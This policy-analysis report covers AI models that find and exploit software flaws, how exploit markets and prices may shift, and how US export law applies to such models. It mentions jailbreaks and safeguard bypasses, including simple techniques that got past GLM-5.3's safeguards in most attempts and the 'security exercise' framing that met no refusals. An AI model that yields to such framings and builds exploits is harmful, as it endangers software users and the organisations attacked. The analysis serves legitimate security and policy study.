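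Mythos Preview and Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, were both tested on flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got most of the way to a working exploit in 29 more attempts.

The figure of 181 counts successful attempts, many of which must have used the same flaws, because Anthropic had reported only 22 Firefox vulnerabilities found with Opus 4.6. The exploits also ran against a test program that imitated one part of Firefox, without the browser's sandbox. On a real user's computer, an attacker would have needed at least one more exploit to escape the sandbox.

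Before Anthropic's Mythos Preview, AI models could already exploit easier targets. The security researcher Sean Heelan gave GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 a zero-day in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter, and they produced more than 40 exploits, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.2 shows how AI can generate real-world cyber exploits*. Anthropic was most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to also combine the pieces into a complete attack, according to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

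In one test, Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing server of FreeBSD, an operating system, and wrote an exploit that gave anyone on the internet full control of the machine. This took several hours, with no human help after the first request. Another company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with guidance from a person.

The model did less well against Linux. After several thousand scans, it found flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but it could not exploit any of them because of Linux's other defences. It did build nearly a dozen exploits, each chaining two to four flaws, that let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the computer.

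The browser results come closest to what brokers buy, but they needed more human help. Mythos Preview built the first stage of attacks on several browsers by itself. Anthropic's researchers then worked with it to extend one into a full chain that reached the core of the operating system when the victim opened a web page. However, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

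### What the searches cost

| Software | Result | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | A 27-year-old flaw that lets an outsider crash the machine, and several dozen other findings | Under $20,000 for about 1,000 runs |
| FFmpeg, which processes video | A 16-year-old flaw and several others | About $10,000 for several hundred runs |
| Linux, starting from a known flaw | An exploit giving an ordinary user full control | Under $1,000, in half a day |
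| Linux, chaining two known flaws | An exploit with the same effect | Under $2,000, in less than a day |

The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which of the thousand runs would succeed. If the "several dozen" findings numbered about 40, the whole search cost up to $500 per finding. Few of those findings would be useful for spying. The OpenBSD flaw only lets an attacker crash the machine, and Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit.

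The two Linux exploits are more useful to an attacker, but Anthropic picked them as its best demonstrations, so their costs may not be typical. They came from a larger test in which the model chose 40 promising flaws from a list of 100 and built working exploits for more than half of them. None of these costs includes staff time, and the researchers spent several days checking and writing up the two Linux exploits alone.

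When Anthropic published its account, software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, so outsiders could check very few of them. Anthropic also published digital fingerprints of some of its reports, which will let it prove later that it had them in April. Its contractors had reviewed 198 reports and given the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them.

### What Mozilla received

Mozilla, which had to fix the flaws, provides better outside evidence. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had identified. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* lists 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Opus 4.6 had found its 22 bugs in two weeks, 14 of them high severity. The two totals do not measure the models alone, because Mozilla had meanwhile built its own system for running many searches at once.

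Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

Mozilla rates a bug by the kind of crash it causes and assumes that an attacker could exploit it with enough work, so a bug can be rated high without anyone having built an exploit. Most bugs with a high rating would give an attacker control of only a sandboxed part of the browser. Some of the reports described ways out of the sandbox, but in these the model could treat the sandboxed part as already taken over through another flaw.

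Mozilla also found some of the model's failures encouraging. Logs showed that the model tried many times to escape by a route human researchers had once used, but Mozilla had closed that route by changing the browser's design. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* reports that, according to Mozilla, an elite human researcher could have found all 271 flaws. The model's advantage was that it found so many in a short time. Members of Project Glasswing have since used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

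### XBOW's Chrome chain

In August 2026, XBOW, a company that sells AI systems for security testing, built a full exploit chain for Chrome in six days. When someone opened a web page in Chrome Beta, the browser's pre-release version, the chain used three flaws to escape the sandbox and start the computer's calculator, a traditional way to prove that an attacker can run any program. Google paid XBOW $250,000, the first award of that size under bounty rules it introduced in April.

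Dolan-Gavitt (2026) explains in *Zero to Calc in Six Days* how people and AI divided the work. Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol searched the source code, tested ideas and developed the separate stages of the exploit chain. XBOW's researchers chose the targets, challenged the agents' results, redirected unproductive searches and decided which parts to join. They also had the agents develop backup routes so that the chain could still work if one stage failed.

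XBOW says a Chrome chain used to take a team of four about six to nine months, or 24 to 36 person-months. That is plausible, since DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees said a single exploit against a popular product takes 6 to 18 months, so three would take 18 to 54. The amount of labor saved depends on how many people supervised the agents. One researcher working for six days is about 0.2 person-months, which would make the new method 120 to 180 times as efficient. Four researchers would be 0.8 person-months, which would make it 30 to 45 times as efficient.

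Even the lower ratio overstates the method's speed, because XBOW had already spent two months on an earlier submission and presumably reused some of what it had learned. Counting both efforts, XBOW worked for a little over two months, so it was three to four times as fast as the human team in calendar time. The ratio also leaves out the years that XBOW's researchers had spent learning which parts of a browser to attack, and any failed campaigns against other targets.

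The ratio also leaves out the cost of computing. XBOW estimates that it used about $40,000 worth of OpenAI's models. At the salary and overheads that Ablon and Bogart assumed, four researchers would cost another $14,000 for the six days, bringing the total to $54,000. The older method would cost $420,000 to $630,000 in labour, about 8 to 12 times as much. The advantage is smaller in money than in person-months, but still large.

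### Exploits made from published fixes

A skilled person used to need days or weeks per flaw to compare the code before and after a fix and build an exploit from the difference.

In June 2026 Anthropic tested how well Mythos Preview could build exploits from security fixes. Given 18 Firefox fixes, the model built 8 working exploits. Given 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is secret, it built 8 complete exploit chains that gave a user with few rights full control of the computer. Anthropic's publicly available models could also build some exploits when the company turned off the safeguards that normally block such requests.

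Attackers can avoid a company's safeguards by using an open-weight model, which anybody can download, modify and run on their own computers. In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed the download by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls.

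The research group Epoch AI then used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox. Mozilla publishes security fixes in its source code before the updated browser reaches users, and describes them as ordinary improvements to avoid drawing attention to the flaws. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the model each current version of Firefox and the information that was public on its release date. They asked it to build a web page that would steal a file from a visitor's computer, such as one containing saved passwords or the cookies that keep someone logged in.

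GLM-5.3 exploited all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. It worked alone after the first instruction, picking out the security fixes and choosing which flaws to combine, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). Its fastest success took 12 hours, within a limit of 48. The published flaws were not enough to exploit the most recent versions, so the model combined them with one that Mozilla did not know about. Epoch AI reported that flaw, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October.

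Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on all the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic test environment. That is at least $17,000 for each of the six versions, though an attacker who already had the set-up would pay only about $1,000. The attacks stole files but did not take over the computer, so their goal was more modest than XBOW's.

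Epoch AI spent about another $100,000 on similar attacks against Chrome, and all of them failed. XBOW had spent less than half as much on computing to break out of Chrome's sandbox, but it used a stronger model and had experts who could redirect the agents. The two results do not show which advantage mattered more, but they suggest that in October an unsophisticated attacker with an open-weight model still could not have exploited Chrome.

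### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI estimated on 16 October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability. According to its *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 had the highest combined cyber score of the open-weight models and matched the leading closed models from six to seven months earlier.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that an earlier pair of open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed the frontier by four to seven months. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's later figure came from different tests and different models, so it does not mean that the gap has widened again.

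An average of many tests can also hide how quickly one ability spreads. NIST reported that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which almost never produced a working exploit in Anthropic's Firefox test. GLM-5.3, the next version, could build complete exploits by itself less than five months after Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could.

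GLM-5.3 was better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, and beat both GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. It trailed both models on ExploitBench. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that this test gives the model a vulnerability and requires it to produce a complete exploit.

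Longer attacks were harder still. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of thirteen simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). No other open-weight model had done as well in Irregular's tests.

Attackers also gained more than the gap in ability suggests, because the best closed models refuse many requests to build exploits. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, while the same techniques never worked on Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits from the comparison, but Epoch AI also met no refusals from GLM-5.3 when it described its Firefox attacks as a security exercise.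 Ament and colleagues noted that, based on early benchmark results, another Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, might be even better at this kind of work.

### AI-built exploits in real attacks

It is much harder to show that attackers have used AI to build a zero-day, because an exploit works the same way whether or not its author used AI.

In May 2026 Google's threat intelligence group reported that a criminal group had a script for bypassing two-factor authentication in an open-source, browser-based tool for managing computers. The script worked only with a valid password. Google had high confidence that the criminals had used AI, because the script contained textbook-style explanations and a severity score that a model had apparently invented. Google considered the case the first of its kind and did not think the criminals had used its own model, Gemini.

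Those clues are good evidence that AI wrote the script but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code. The criminals had planned to attack many targets at once, but Google warned the software maker and may have stopped them in time. The case is thus clearer evidence that criminals had an AI-built zero-day than that they used it.

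An AI company can produce better evidence when attackers use its own service, because it can read their requests. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, and that the model had carried out most of the work. Anthropic based the attribution on the group's activity in its Claude accounts. The hackers relied mainly on freely available tools, so this is an example of AI running an attack and provides little evidence about AI-built zero-days.

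Open-weight models remove this source of evidence, since only the attacker sees the requests. A security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). This shows interest, but not that anyone has built a working zero-day. If someone does, investigators will probably have to rely on clues in the code, which a careful attacker can delete.

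### From a working exploit to a product

AI has clearly been able to find serious flaws in large numbers since at least April 2026. It has also proved many of them exploitable, working alone on FreeBSD and with expert direction on Chrome. No published test shows AI supplying a product that an intelligence agency would buy.

An agency would expect an exploit to come close to Shwartz's standard of working about 95% of the time on a wide range of devices. Anthropic's and XBOW's exploits had to work only on the systems on which they were demonstrated. Carlini and colleagues say their Linux exploits would probably break if the same software were rebuilt with different settings. XBOW had no reason to hide its attack or keep it working, because it planned to tell Google how the exploit chain worked.

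The Firefox experiment offers some evidence on maintenance, a large part of what agencies pay for. GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on each new version within two days for about $1,000. A supplier could offer that as a service, but a customer might have to wait up to two days after every update, and each attack relied partly on a flaw that Mozilla was about to fix.

The rest of the work may suit AI well. Testing an exploit a thousand times on each configuration and repairing whatever fails is tedious for people, but it gives a model a clear measure of success. Exploit companies may already be using AI for this, but they would have no reason to publish the results, since describing a reliable exploit could help the software maker fix the flaw.

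## What AI does to the exploit market and to the law

When a product becomes cheaper to make, sellers usually make more of it and the price falls. Exploits are more complicated because buyers are also paying for a flaw that others don't know about. An AI model that helps a supplier find a flaw can help the software maker or a rival government find it too. Cheaper discovery therefore puts more exploits on the market but makes each one less likely to last.

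Suppose a browser has 100 serious flaws, and a supplier and the browser's maker each find five of them at random. The maker will probably miss all of the supplier's five. If AI lets each side find 70, the maker will on average know about 49 of the supplier's 70. That leaves the supplier with about 21 secret flaws rather than five, but the supplier can't tell which ones are secret until the fixes come out. If both sides use the same model, their finds will probably overlap even more.

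In 2026, several companies found the same serious flaw in PHP, the programming language behind much of the web. According to *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026), the security firm Calif reported it on 11 August and another firm, Wiz, on 24 August. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw on 18 September. The head of a fourth company, Chainguard, said his team heard that a PHP bug was coming and found it that night with a leading AI model. PHP released its fix on 21 October, 71 days after the first report. By then, an agency that had bought the flaw in July would have been sharing it with at least four companies. One case can't show how often this happens, and anyone can read PHP's source code, which makes it easier for several people to find the same flaw than in a phone's secret code.

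### Margin Research's "half-day"

*Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) proposes the name "half-day" for exploits in this position. Claudia d'Antoine is chief executive of Margin Research, a firm that works in this market. She defines a half-day as a zero-day in software that AI models search so heavily that the exploit's owner must expect someone else to find the flaw soon. The software maker doesn't know about the flaw yet, so for a short time the exploit is as valuable as any other zero-day. Buyers used to weigh the risk of continuing to use an exploit once its flaw became public, but with a half-day they have to weigh that risk before they pay.

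She expects the market to swing quickly between too many exploits and too few. An agency could buy an exploit that duplicates several it already has, or find that a rival has the same one. She thinks suppliers will need automation and teams, because a lone hacker can no longer count on perfecting one exploit for a huge payment. She also thinks customers should work more closely with a wider range of companies.

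That advice would suit a company like Margin, and d'Antoine gives no figures for exploit lifetimes or prices to support it. Her evidence of growing supply is a sharp rise in published vulnerabilities, but she acknowledges that this does not directly mean more useful exploits. The basic mechanism is still sound, and the PHP case fits it.

D'Antoine also warns that using someone else's tool to find a flaw may ruin the flaw's value. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company requires customer data for that model to be kept for 30 days to investigate misuse. A supplier who used Fable 5 to build an exploit would therefore leave a record with a company that helps software makers fix flaws. Suppliers who want secrecy have a reason to run an open-weight model on their own computers, even if it is less capable.

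### What a shorter life costs the buyer

Suppose an agency loses its access to a target as soon as someone else finds the flaw its exploit uses. If the risk of rediscovery is constant, with a yearly chance of *q*, the exploit's expected life in months is 12 ÷ −ln(1 − *q*). When *q* is 6%, close to the RAND estimate, the expected life is 194 months, or about 16 years. It falls to 13 months when *q* is 60%.

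| Expected value of the access | 6% a year | 60% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Rediscovery is the only danger | $19.4 million | $1.3 million |
| The agency needs access for at most three years | $3.3 million | $1.2 million |
| The agency needs access for at most one month | $99,700 | $96,300 |
| No time limit, but other causes also end half of all exploits each year | $1.6 million | $750,000 |

The first row shows a 93% fall, but hardly any buyer could collect the $19.4 million, because people replace their phones and programmers rewrite code. The other rows are more realistic. An agency that wants to watch a foreign ministry for three years loses nearly two-thirds of the value, while a police force that needs to get into one phone this month loses almost nothing.

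Nobody has measured a rate of 60%. In *What Is a Bug Worth?*, Ellis (2026) argues that because of AI, the 12.7% rate found by Herr and colleagues is now a minimum. Ellis concedes that the rate for the best privately held exploits is unknown, and it may have risen much less.

A higher rediscovery rate would also weaken the case for governments keeping flaws secret. If an agency withholds 100 flaws for a year, others would find about six of them at the lower rate and 60 at the higher one. Most of the evidence on rediscovery available to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process predates these models.

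### Have prices collapsed, or risen for the hardest targets?

Software makers' bounties give the clearest view of prices, and bounties for ordinary flaws have fallen. In April 2026 Google cut what it pays for many single bugs in Chrome. It said it was prioritizing flaws that are "more challenging for automated AI tooling to find", according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M*. Google still expected its total payments for 2026 to exceed the record $17.1 million of 2025, SecurityWeek reported, so it planned to buy more flaws at lower prices.

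Since June, Apple has instead capped how many reports a researcher can have open and imposed a 30-day cooling-off period, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. Researchers can still submit reports and ask for a higher limit, although D'Antoine calls the change a pause in the bounty programme.

The cap has already delayed at least one serious report. A company called Bynario had reached its limit, so it could not submit an exploit that could give an attacker unrestricted access to a Mac, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026). Apple has since contacted Bynario and is reviewing its work. Brokers have no such limit, so a cap meant to keep out worthless reports could send some good exploits to brokers instead.

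Evidence that prices are rising for the hardest targets is mixed. Google now offers up to $1.5 million for a zero-click attack that takes over the security chip in its Pixel phones and survives a restart, and half that if it doesn't. In 2025, Apple doubled its top award to $2 million for exploit chains as capable as spyware. That was before Mythos Preview, so stronger phone defences are a likelier reason than AI.

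Brokers' offers have not changed much either. Crowdfense's top offers for iPhone and Android exploits were the same in 2026 as in 2024. This is weak evidence that prices are stable, because published lists can lag behind real prices, but it supports neither forecast.

Ellis expects the market to split between a few very expensive exploit chains and a mass of cheap tools. Part of the argument comes from Mark Dowd, a co-founder of Azimuth, the firm that unlocked the San Bernardino phone. Dowd thinks AI helps experts most, because they know where to look and can quickly reject a model's plausible but wrong ideas. This fits XBOW's work on its Chrome chain, where the company's researchers redirected the AI agents throughout. But expertise may not keep prices high for long, because XBOW's reward was about six times its computing bill, and a profit like that will attract other skilled teams.

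Shorter exploit lifespans could also increase demand. An agency that wants three years of unbroken access would need between three and four exploits on average at an annual rediscovery rate of 60%, but little more than one at 6%. It would pay less for each exploit but might spend more in total. Subscriptions would suit the agency better than single purchases, and would favour firms that can produce replacements quickly.

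### Can defenders use up the supply of flaws?

The third forecast is that software makers will find most of the flaws in their own products, leaving attackers little to buy. Mozilla's 423 security fixes in April look like a step in that direction. Apple's iOS 26.6 credited AI tools and laboratories, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex, with more fixes than a 9to5Mac writer had ever seen in one release.

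A large number of fixes could mean that the supply of flaws is running out or that it is much bigger than anyone thought. A better test is whether later searches of the same code find fewer flaws. Firefox had not passed that test by the autumn, since GLM-5.3's attacks in October still turned up a flaw that Mozilla didn't know about. In November, *TORtilla with Onion* (Roque, 2026) described an attack that reveals the real IP address of someone using Tor Browser, which is built on Firefox.

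Software makers can also prevent whole classes of flaws. Ellis notes that memory-safety flaws in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to under 50 in 2024, as Google wrote more new code in Rust, a language designed to prevent them. Most of that decline came before AI could find flaws at scale. Ellis expects AI to help most where one company both writes the software and delivers the updates, as Apple does, and to help less with free software maintained by volunteers and with office network equipment.

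Even a search that found every unknown flaw would leave attackers with n-days, the known flaws that some users haven't patched. AI can now turn a fix into an exploit within days, but people don't install updates much faster than before. Ellis cites an analysis by the security company Bitsight that found organisations had fixed only about 40% of the flaws on a US government list of exploited vulnerabilities by the official deadline. Agencies already rely on old flaws for much of their work, and these may become cheaper and more plentiful while zero-days in the best-defended products become scarcer.

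### Who becomes the supplier?

AI companies have the best models and increasingly employ the kind of experts that established exploit firms have. D'Antoine writes that many leading offensive researchers now work for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. These companies are not known to sell exploits to governments, but they decide who can use their models to build them.

So far AI companies have given defenders a head start. Anthropic did this with Project Glasswing, and OpenAI's Patch the Planet works with outside researchers, including Calif, to find and report flaws. Once these programmes get a flaw fixed, brokers can no longer sell it as a zero-day. But the head start over open-weight models lasted less than five months, and PHP's developers needed nearly half that time to release one set of fixes.

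Access now also depends on the American government. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol, the model XBOW later used against Chrome, to about 20 organisations approved by the White House. Steptoe reports that the list was secret and that nobody could apply to join it. OpenAI objected to making this the normal procedure. An American exploit firm left off such a list would have to wait or use a weaker model, while a well-connected one could gain an advantage unrelated to its skill.

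Intelligence agencies also want these models, although parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June. The Economist reported that, according to Senator Mark Warner, the head of the NSA had said Mythos broke into "almost all" of a classified environment within hours. *The AI Kill Switch*, by saanyaojha, points out that it is unclear from public accounts whether this was a test network or how much access the model had at the start. An agency whose own staff can break into networks with these models might buy fewer exploits.

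A government without hackers could download an open-weight model, but it would get much less than a Pegasus customer does. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox only stole files, and experts had set them up. A police force would also need an implant, servers and someone who could tell whether a failed attack had alerted the suspect. Attacking an unpatched office server is a more realistic use. The force would probably do better to hire a small contractor to run the model. Cheap AI could help companies like i-Soon, which charged by the mailbox, more than it helps their customers.

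### The June 2026 order

The American government first used export law against an AI model on 12 June 2026. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it shut both models down worldwide.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said it could make a cyber weapon work, while Anthropic said the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

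Restricting one company's models could do little about similar models elsewhere. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download (Graylin and Rosenwasser 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*). Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a British test of a long cyberattack in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview.

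Two weeks later, the department let some "trusted" American firms use Mythos again, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained restricted to approved organisations while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government, according to ICTbusiness' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*.

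### Is an exploit-writing model a controlled tool?

Commerce sent the company an "is informed" letter instead of relying on the intrusion-software rules. Such a letter imposes a licence requirement on one company without a new regulation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that the letter cited a rule on military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied to foreigners of every nationality. An earlier rule would have put the weights of some models (the numbers that make up a trained model) on the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

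The existing entry for hacking software could in principle cover a model, because it controls software "specially designed" to generate intrusion software. Under the EAR, an item generally meets that test if its development gave it the properties peculiarly responsible for the controlled function, though some general-purpose software is excluded. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically for hacking, so its ability to write exploits is probably not enough to meet the test. The case for covering GLM-5.3 is a little stronger, since Z.ai trained it to find vulnerabilities, but finding a flaw is different from generating the software that exploits it.

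The rule fits specialised products better. If a company retrains an open-weight model to do nothing but write exploits, or builds a system around the model to deliver those exploits to phones, it will have trouble calling the result general-purpose. A security-testing company could face the same problem, because the definition depends on what the software does. No public ruling appears to settle any of these cases.

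The EAR's exclusion for published software probably covers model weights posted online under a permissive licence. American export law also had little authority over the original release of GLM-5.3, because its developer, Z.ai, is Chinese. But the exclusion for the model doesn't cover everything made with it, so a researcher in Texas who uses GLM-5.3 to write a secret exploit and sells it abroad faces the same rules as someone who wrote it by hand.

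### Who exports when a foreigner asks for an exploit?

Suppose an official in Abu Dhabi asks a model on an American company's servers to exploit a flaw in Chrome. The official receives an answer but not the model's weights. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that the company has probably not exported the model, because the bureau has long treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR and has said that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument against the order. Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on enough of its answers.

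Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that controlled information in a model's answer stays controlled even though AI wrote it. It also argues that the exporter is the company running the model, because the company decides who can use the service, and that the official is only the recipient. A private reply to one person would not count as published, and the company could owe a civil penalty even if the official had tricked the model into answering.

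On that reading, the AI company, like the researcher selling to a London broker, might need a licence for the explanation but not for the exploit. If the official's prompt revealed a plan to break into other people's devices, the company could not use the licence exception for cybersecurity items. Companies have a legal as well as an ethical reason to make their models refuse such requests. According to the Just Security article, neither the Commerce Department nor the State Department has issued authoritative guidance on AI outputs.

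Later American measures haven't settled whether a model's answer is an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. A Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November covers data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). The rule could make it harder for Chinese companies to train new models abroad, but it concerns access to chips rather than models' answers.

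The administration also has a framework for reviewing the most capable models, but had not published it by mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, writes that outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing them with foreign governments. An allied agency that wants to use an American model instead of an exploit supplier therefore cannot be sure it will be allowed to.

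The United States and China may both limit open-weight models. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that Washington seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List and that Beijing was considering restricting exports of Chinese models. Beijing's limits would do more to keep future models from foreign exploit suppliers, because they could stop developers from posting the weights at all. They would come too late for GLM-5.3, since neither government can recall the copies that people have already downloaded.
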